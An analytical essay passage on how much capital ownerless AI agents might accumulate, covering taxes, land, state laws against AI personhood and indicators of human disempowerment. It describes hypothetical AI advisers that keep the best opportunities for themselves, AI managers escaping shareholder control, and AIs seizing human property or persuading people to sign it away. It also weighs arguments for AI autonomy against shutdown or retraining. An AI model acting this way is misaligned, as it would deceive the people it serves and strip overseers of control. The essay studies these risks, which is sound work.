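Trammell and Patel assume that people will go on owning the capital. They expect family trusts and charitable foundations to hold a growing share of the world's wealth, but don't consider that AI might hold some itself. If it can, their reasons for expecting patient investors to end up with most of the wealth apply to AI too. It would be odd if AI did all the work and made all the investment decisions but never acquired property.

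In a reply published with the essay, a reader predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. The reader argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that people can't easily buy a little of everything because much of it is hard to value from outside. AI would know better than people which assets were worth owning.

Trammell and Patel's best answer is that investors with the same budget will be able to buy equally good AI advice. They accept that some investors may profit from private knowledge for a while, but expect that knowledge to go out of date. This assumes the advisers are loyal. If an adviser kept the best opportunities for itself, as Orphan AI did with its unpatented inventions, its wealth would grow faster than its clients' wealth, however good its advice looked to them.

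Human owners could also lose capital through confiscation. If they lose a fraction *μ* of their capital each year, the net gap widens by *μ*. Property rights are secure only if somebody enforces them, and a government that no longer needed human workers or soldiers would have less reason to protect human owners. Trammell and Patel hope people could keep political power because the ability to destroy may remain widespread even when the ability to produce does not. The same reply objects that engineered viruses would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state that runs on machines.

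Epoch AI has examined a related problem, which is how to give ordinary people a secure claim on capital once their labour is worth little. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give:

- A universal basic income pays cash, and citizens influence the capital only through their votes.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can also vote on how companies behave and collect dividends wherever they move.
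- Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares directly.
- In the extreme version, each citizen also gets a device that can direct, shut down or destroy particular machines.

Trammell and Ho think the common worry about basic income, that the state might stop paying people it no longer needs, may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not consider very valuable. But they see why people would want something more secure. They discuss control by people, not capital that AI owns, but the ranking is useful there too. A citizen who received only cash might spend it all, leaving human-owned capital no larger than before.

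### Patient human owners

The growth gap compares ownerless agents with the average of everyone else, but that average would change over time as owners who save more came to hold a growing share of human-owned capital. In the long run, the relevant comparison is therefore with the most patient human owners.

Suppose people and trusts holding 1% of the world's capital, or $5 trillion, reinvest as fully and as skilfully as ownerless agents do. Both groups' capital then grows at the same rate, and faster than everyone else's. If the ownerless agents start with $5 billion, their share of the world's capital tends towards 0.1%, however much faster their capital grows than the average owner's. This is strategy-stealing applied to investment, and it works even if only a small minority of people invest this way.

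Trammell and Patel's account also implies that rich people have an advantage over poor agents. They expect wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit to keep doing so. Ownerless agents start with almost nothing. They would also find it hard to invest in private companies, which usually deal with large investors and whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

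Taking the right amount of risk means roughly following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year, an investor who puts everything into it will typically end up with about what they started with, since the doublings and halvings cancel out. An investor who keeps half their wealth in it, rebalancing every year, will typically grow their wealth by about 6% a year. Small investors who want to catch up have to take more risk than the Kelly rule recommends, and Trammell and Patel warn that most of them will go bust. In a population of ambitious ownerless agents, many would probably go bankrupt and a few would become very rich.

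Ownerless agents are better placed than human owners to commit to preserving their capital. A human fortune can last for a century and then pass to an heir who spends it, and in an automated economy the family could hardly ever earn it back. Trusts can restrict what heirs do, and AI might make such restrictions easier to enforce. If the patient human owners still spent 1% of their capital a year, the ownerless agents would catch up, but this would take about 690 years, giving people centuries to notice and respond.

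### Taxes and transfers

A tax on capital changes the ownerless share only if it treats ownerless agents and people differently or moves wealth between them. If a government taxes all capital at the same yearly rate *τ* and people spend the proceeds, both groups' capital grows more slowly, but the gap between their growth rates stays the same. If the proceeds instead become human-owned capital, some of the ownerless agents' wealth passes to people every year. This amount increases as the agents get richer, so their share levels off at 1 − *τ*/(*a* − *b*), assuming no other losses. With a growth gap of 10 percentage points, the share would level off at 80% under a 2% tax and 50% under a 5% tax, and would fall towards zero under a tax of 10% or more.

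Growiec and colleagues say that individuals should not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings of universal basic capital, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. The same rule would stop people from selling their shares to ownerless agents, which gives universal basic capital an advantage over basic income that is unrelated to inequality among people.

Other taxes would be less effective. A tax on AI services loses its effect in the long run as their share of income shrinks. A consumption tax could widen the gap, because people would pay it and an agent that reinvested everything would not. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood, who similarly conclude that taxing consumption may fail if AI uses a lot of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

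Governments would also have to collect the tax. Capital can move abroad, and high returns make it move faster. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. If ownerless agents avoided a 2% tax that people paid and the government then spent, the gap would widen by 2 percentage points.

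Permits might be harder to avoid. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and others in which countries would cap the production of robots and compute, then auction tradable permits to build them. A builder would pay before the machine exists, and so would have less opportunity to hide it. A government could also refuse to sell permits to anyone who can't name a human owner, although the proposal as described doesn't include this.

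### Land and energy

In the 23-year example, with returns of 100% and owners spending half, human-owned capital would have to grow 100,000-fold before ownerless agents owned as much. Land, energy or minerals would almost certainly become too scarce to sustain that growth long before then. People and governments already own most of these resources, and could charge whatever rent the agents were able to pay.

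This may not help for some time. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income, and that share shows few signs of rising. Land is also still cheap in many places. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so $5 billion would buy more than 5 million acres. The resource share would rise towards 100% only as solar panels and robot factories filled the world. By then, ownerless agents might have bought a good deal of land, or moved to international waters or space, where no country's property law applies.

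Existing owners would keep their advantage only if they held on to their land. Selling it would give them money to invest, but the agents who bought it would own an asset whose income was about to rise. Land is at least easy to tax and regulate, because it can't be moved abroad. Growiec and colleagues make a similar point about electricity, which governments can measure with existing meters.

### Laws against AI property

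The most direct way to narrow the gap is to ban AI from owning anything. Some US states have started to do this indirectly by declaring that AI can't be a legal person. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts four such laws, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026), and similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

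These laws change little for now, because AI systems already have no legal rights. Alexander and Caviola say the main effect is to prevent judges from granting AI systems rights. None of the laws has an expiry date, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out, but they may not all survive, because the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's in court on separation-of-powers grounds.

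Other states have only proposals. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state was not among the four with a law in September. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than a general ban on personhood by expressly forbidding AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). In November, the state was reported as unlikely to act in 2026 (Trau, 2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). A Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September to ensure AI isn't considered a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

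Companies are the obvious way around these laws because a company is already a legal person that can own property. Alexander and Caviola note that the four laws do not address whether AI can run one. Delaware is considering a bill that would explicitly allow it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the plan, under which an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" and could direct it to buy, hold and sell property. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state.

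A company of this kind would still have an owner, a single member responsible for keeping it adequately funded. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would require that member to be able to terminate the agent, and would end the programme after 30 months. The bill was still a draft in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). By then the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had written to Delaware's governor to request documents about it (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) regard the plan as a step towards companies with no people in them, and want the law to require human control.

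Four US states have laws denying AI legal personhood, but none of these laws clearly stops an AI-run company from building up wealth. A ban also can't prevent an agent from holding digital money in a wallet. Human nominees could hold other assets for the agent, and a single country with permissive rules could register companies for agents everywhere. Argentina might become such a country. Alexander and Caviola oppose broad bans on personhood and suggest narrower rules that bar AI from bank accounts or the stock market. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth even without legal status.

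Enforcement should become easier as ownerless agents get richer, because they would eventually need physical capital. A data centre or a robot factory has an address, a power connection and usually an entry in a land register, so officials can find it and ask who owns it. Even partial enforcement would slow the agents' growth. Seizing a tenth of their capital every year would cancel a growth gap of 10 percentage points, but only a fifth of a 50-point gap.

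## Whether the share measures human exclusion

Laws against AI property make sense only if a growing ownerless share is bad for people. The main worry is human exclusion, in which people lose their claim on what the economy produces and their say over what it does. The ownerless share would measure exclusion if this argument held:

1. Whoever holds a given fraction of the world's resources has about the same fraction of influence over the economy.
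2. Ownerless agents answer to no person, so people have none of the influence that comes with those agents' resources.
3. People have all the influence that comes with everything else.
4. Therefore, the ownerless share of resources equals the share of influence that people have lost.

The argument is appealing because spending influences what gets produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and workers' pay at around 60%, so people account for most of both demand and supply. If ownerless agents did a tenth of the world's spending, roughly a tenth of production would probably go to whatever they wanted. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument similarly treats influence as roughly proportional to resources.

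All three premises can fail, though. The most doubtful is the unstated assumption of most ownership statistics, that people control whatever they own.

### Exclusion when every AI has an owner

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep economies, cultures and states working in their interest both through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems depend on them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did this work instead, the government could ignore them and still function. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

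Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but their argument that people could lose influence would work just as well if every system had a human owner. Even with the ownerless share at zero, a government could tax AI companies, pay everyone a generous income and have little reason to listen to them.

The same example shows why wealth can be a poor guide to influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures empowerment, or how strongly a person's own actions affect what happens next. An outcome can remain possible for someone but depend entirely on what others do. People living on government payments might be able to buy everything they could before, yet have no way to keep the payments coming. The paper also describes an AI assistant that reduces a bystander's influence by helping someone else. So an owned agent can disempower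 other people even when it does exactly what its owner wants.

Owners may not have much control either. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge points out that shareholders know far less about a company than its managers do, and that someone who invests in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them closely. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but not much else. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and could coordinate more easily. Millidge therefore thinks human disempowerment might become irreversible well before AI owns more than people do.

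Most of Millidge's essay, however, is about people losing ownership itself. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100–200 years they had become minor players. Much of the growth was in factories and railways, and the people who built these often started with little capital and reinvested their profits. Landlords couldn't capture those profits through rent. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus, but he knew much less than an industrialist about what a factory would earn. An ownerless agent renting chips would have the same advantage over its hosting company.

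Millidge argues that even a small loss to newcomers in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners' share. At 1% a round, half of it would be gone after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents usually capture less than half of the new value, and at a loss of 50% a round they would keep about 3% of their original share after five rounds. But this holds only if nothing flows back. If newcomers gained 1% of the owners' share each round and people recovered 4% of the newcomers' capital through taxes, the newcomers' share would level off at 20%. Newcomers can also be people, as the industrialists were. If the newcomers in an AI economy are companies with human owners, wealth moves from some people to others and the ownerless share doesn't rise.

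Most people could be excluded even if human owners kept full control. If 10,000 people owned everything, the ownerless share would be zero even though nearly all of humanity would have no say. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality under full automation unless governments adopt a global, highly progressive tax on capital. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, in which the powerful have less reason to care about everyone else. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, thezvi asks why anyone should assume that humans would keep the capital or control of the decisions. The assumption is harder to defend for control than for ownership, because a court can enforce a title more easily than it can make an owner understand what an AI manager is doing.

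### The indicators in Gradual Disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose several economic indicators of human influence. Unlike the ownerless share, they include AI that has owners.

| Indicator | What it adds to the ownerless share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital | Output from owned AI | National accounts record an owned agent's earnings as company profit |
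| Unsupervised AI spending | Purchases that owned agents make without approval | A spending limit is a weak form of supervision |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Companies whose managers defer to AI | A person can sign a decision without having judged it |
| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Wealth moving to businesses that need few people | The owners of those businesses may be people |

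These indicators could differ greatly from the ownerless share. Suppose AI produces $48 trillion of the world's $120 trillion in yearly output, including $1.2 trillion from ownerless agents. AI's share of GDP is then 40%, but the ownerless share of economic activity is only 1%. People have lost control of 1% of output if all the owned agents serve them and none of the ownerless ones do, but 40% if none of the agents serve them. The actual figure depends mostly on the owned agents, and the ownerless share doesn't measure whether they serve people.

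If AI's share of GDP is measured by income from AI services, it could fall even while AI takes over most decisions. This would happen if that income shrinks in the long run, as it does in the model by Growiec and colleagues. Measuring unsupervised spending avoids this problem because it depends on who chose each purchase, though the x402 records cover only a small part of that spending.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest cultural and political indicators. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content people create and how common close relationships with AI are. The political ones include AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Complexity seems a weak indicator, since people wrote many incomprehensible laws without AI. They also want to track AI's part in activities such as lobbying, which turn one kind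 of power into another. AI systems with a small economic share could gain a lot of political influence that way.

None of these indicators defines how much influence people have lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone. It warns that people may lose control in steps so small that nobody notices until their authority is gone.

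### Getting richer with a smaller share

People's share of wealth can fall while the amount they own grows. Suppose the world's capital grows 100-fold, from $500 trillion to $50,000 trillion, while people's share falls from 100% to 10%. They would then own $5,000 trillion, ten times as much as before. Millidge thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

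Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second if AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land rose 20-fold in the example above, people with ten times as much money could afford only half as much land. Whether a smaller share hurts people therefore depends on the prices of necessities.

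One can also object on moral grounds to treating a smaller human share as a loss. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts Millidge's conclusion but denies that peaceful disempowerment is necessarily bad. The case for AI autonomy starts from the idea that a mind's rights should not depend on what it is made of. Parents let their children grow up, earn money and become powerful, even though the children may want different things. If an AI has lasting preferences and can plan as well as an adult, it may deserve similar freedom. Violent disempowerment would still be a catastrophe, but a peaceful change in which people kept their property and safety might not be.

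This case depends on AI systems having interests that matter morally, which is uncertain. Even if it is correct, people would still have less influence than before. The ownerless share could then be a good measure of human exclusion but a bad measure of how well the world was going.

### Property rights for AI

Some writers think people would be safer if AI could own property. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants cheap goods and protection from theft, and has little reason to care whether the locals share the retiree's values. Hanson expects that people's savings would buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans.

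Salib and Goldstein base their argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* on a game-theoretic model in which humans and moderately powerful AIs have conflicting goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs in the model are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
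| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

However, small contracts are enforceable. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. For this to work, AIs need the right to make contracts, own what they earn and sue for damage.

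Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value of later payoffs, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is sufficient. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, the whole series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year at one trade a day, but less than 1% a year at one trade a month. The argument is much stronger for humans and AIs who trade frequently.

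It also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything, because a very productive AI would save time by hiring people for less valuable tasks. They accept that this could fail, for instance if AI needed the energy that keeps people alive, and that AIs could use their wealth to buy weapons or make themselves more intelligent. They suggest that AIs should lose their rights if they use their resources in ways that make them more dangerous to people.

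Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* doesn't require human work to stay valuable. Alaska has roughly $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. AIs with their own property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if people did nothing but live off their investments.

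Assadi's main historical example in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* is the Bolsheviks' seizure of farms and factories after 1917. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so seizure can't account for the whole collapse. Assadi concedes that British settlers in Tasmania probably gained from taking everything. He expects AI to resemble that case only if a powerful AI society appears suddenly, and puts the chance of an explosive software-driven takeoff at 5–10%.

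Giving AIs property rights would raise the ownerless share by law, but it might also make people safer. Under his version of these rights, Assadi expects companies to train AIs that choose to hand over their wages to cover training costs. Such an AI would be ownerless because the company couldn't direct it, but most of its earnings would go to people. The ownerless share of capability could therefore approach 100% while the ownerless share of capital stayed small.

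The main reply is that AIs might respect each other's property but not ours. They could agree not to steal from each other because each could retaliate, and people who couldn't retaliate would be left out. A sufficiently persuasive AI might not even have to break the law, since it could get people to sign their property away.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, similarly objects that AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and take property only from the second group. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will expect newer models to replace them, so they won't want a rule that lets others rob the obsolete. Filan then imagines AIs that will never become obsolete and do 60% of the work, while weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might demand higher wages or refuse to work if the strong ones robbed humans. Filan points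 out that the strong AIs could take the weaker ones' hardware and run more copies of themselves.

Assadi's answer is plausible for an economy with many kinds of AI and frequent turnover. It is much less convincing if old AIs can upgrade themselves, because they would have no reason to fear obsolescence. The ownerless share can't help settle the matter because it counts human property at full value until someone takes it, so it could be 5% one day and 95% the next.

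### Small shares with great influence

Influence isn't always proportional to resources, even when property is secure. Voting in companies is an example. Suppose decisions need more than half of the votes, and ownerless agents hold shares in two companies.

| | Human investor A | Human investor B | Ownerless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Second company | 51% | 9% | 40% |

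In the first company, any two of the three holders can win a vote together. The agents have as much voting power as either investor, and they decide every vote on which the investors disagree. In the second company, investor A wins every vote alone, so the agents' 40% never changes the result.

Coordination can matter more than the size of a holding. Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shares. Ownerless agents hold 100 and always vote together, while 900 people hold one each and each vote by tossing a coin. The agents' side would win more than 99.9% of votes. Real shareholders often vote alike, which would reduce the agents' advantage, but a thousand copies of one model would probably be more united than a thousand people.

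Threats of war can also make the share a poor guide to who ends up with resources. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with humans and AIs equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% on average, so neither should accept less to keep the peace, however much it held beforehand. Ownerless agents with only 10% could still demand 40%. If they held 40% but were certain to lose, people could fight and end up with 80% of the original resources instead of 60%, so the agents' wealth wouldn't protect them.

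Proportionality is a better approximation for everyday purchases, where a buyer with twice the money can usually buy about twice as much. It is least reliable for votes, political bargaining and control of something that everyone else needs, such as the only supplier of a part.

### Four cases

The table below sorts agents by whether they have an owner and whether they serve people. Here, an agent serves people if people benefit from what it does and can still affect it, at least by refusing to deal with it.

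| Agent | Example | What the ownerless share counts as lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, serves people | A delegate that negotiates for someone and follows their corrections | Nothing | Right |
| Owned, doesn't serve people | An AI-run company whose shareholders can't understand or change its decisions | Nothing | Too low |
| Ownerless, serves people | A trusted arbiter that keeps working after its owner dies | All its resources | Too high |
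| Ownerless, doesn't serve people | A trading agent that reinvests everything in copies of itself | All its resources | Right |

The arbiter is a borderline case. People benefit from it and can take their disputes elsewhere, but nobody can instruct it. Someone who cares only about human control might say that it belongs in the share.

It follows from the table that, if every resource brings equal influence, the ownerless share minus the true loss of human control equals the resources of ownerless agents that serve people minus the resources of owned agents that don't. Suppose ownerless agents hold 2% of capital and half of that serves people, while owned agents that don't serve people control another 30%. People have then lost control of 31% of capital, so the ownerless share understates the loss by 29 percentage points.

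The ownerless share can overstate human exclusion by no more than its own size, which is close to zero today, but it can understate exclusion by as much as all the capital that owned AI controls. A low share is therefore weak evidence that people are in charge, but a high share would be much stronger evidence that they aren't, unless the law had deliberately given AI property rights.

### What to report alongside the share

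Forecasters could cover most of these gaps by publishing a few other figures with the ownerless share:

- **What people can afford.** The median person's income should be compared with the prices of food, housing and energy, because average wealth can rise while necessities become unaffordable.
- **How capital is divided among people.** The fraction held by the poorest 90% would reveal exclusion by a small group of human owners.
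- **Whether owners can change what their AI does.** Auditors could pick a sample of companies, have the owners order a real change, and check whether it happened. This would be more informative than counting decisions that carry a human signature.
- **How much AI does without supervision.** AI's share of GDP and unsupervised AI spending would both include owned agents.
- **How concentrated ownerless holdings are.** The largest blocks under common control matter more than the number of agents, especially if they include deciding votes or essential supplies.

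Researchers have also started to measure influence at the level of individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who relies on an AI for advice. The index is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with the AI, both measured against the person's original goals. A positive number means the AI has left them worse off. The index is theoretical, and the paper defers the case where the AI changes what the person wants.

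*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI. In a sample of user-rated conversations, signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs rose noticeably from June 2025. The proportion of conversations with at least moderate signs of user vulnerability, which can make disempowerment more likely, reached about 4% by November. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, so these figures are better for following trends than for estimating how many people are affected.

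Together, the figures would suggest what was going wrong. If unsupervised spending rose and the ownerless share didn't, owners would be giving up control of agents they still owned, and a ban on AI property would not address this. If the ownerless share rose while incomes and the results of the owner audits held steady, people would be losing relative influence without yet losing their living standards or their control of owned AI. The most urgent warning, whoever owned the agents, would be a fall in what the median person could afford while total output was growing fast.
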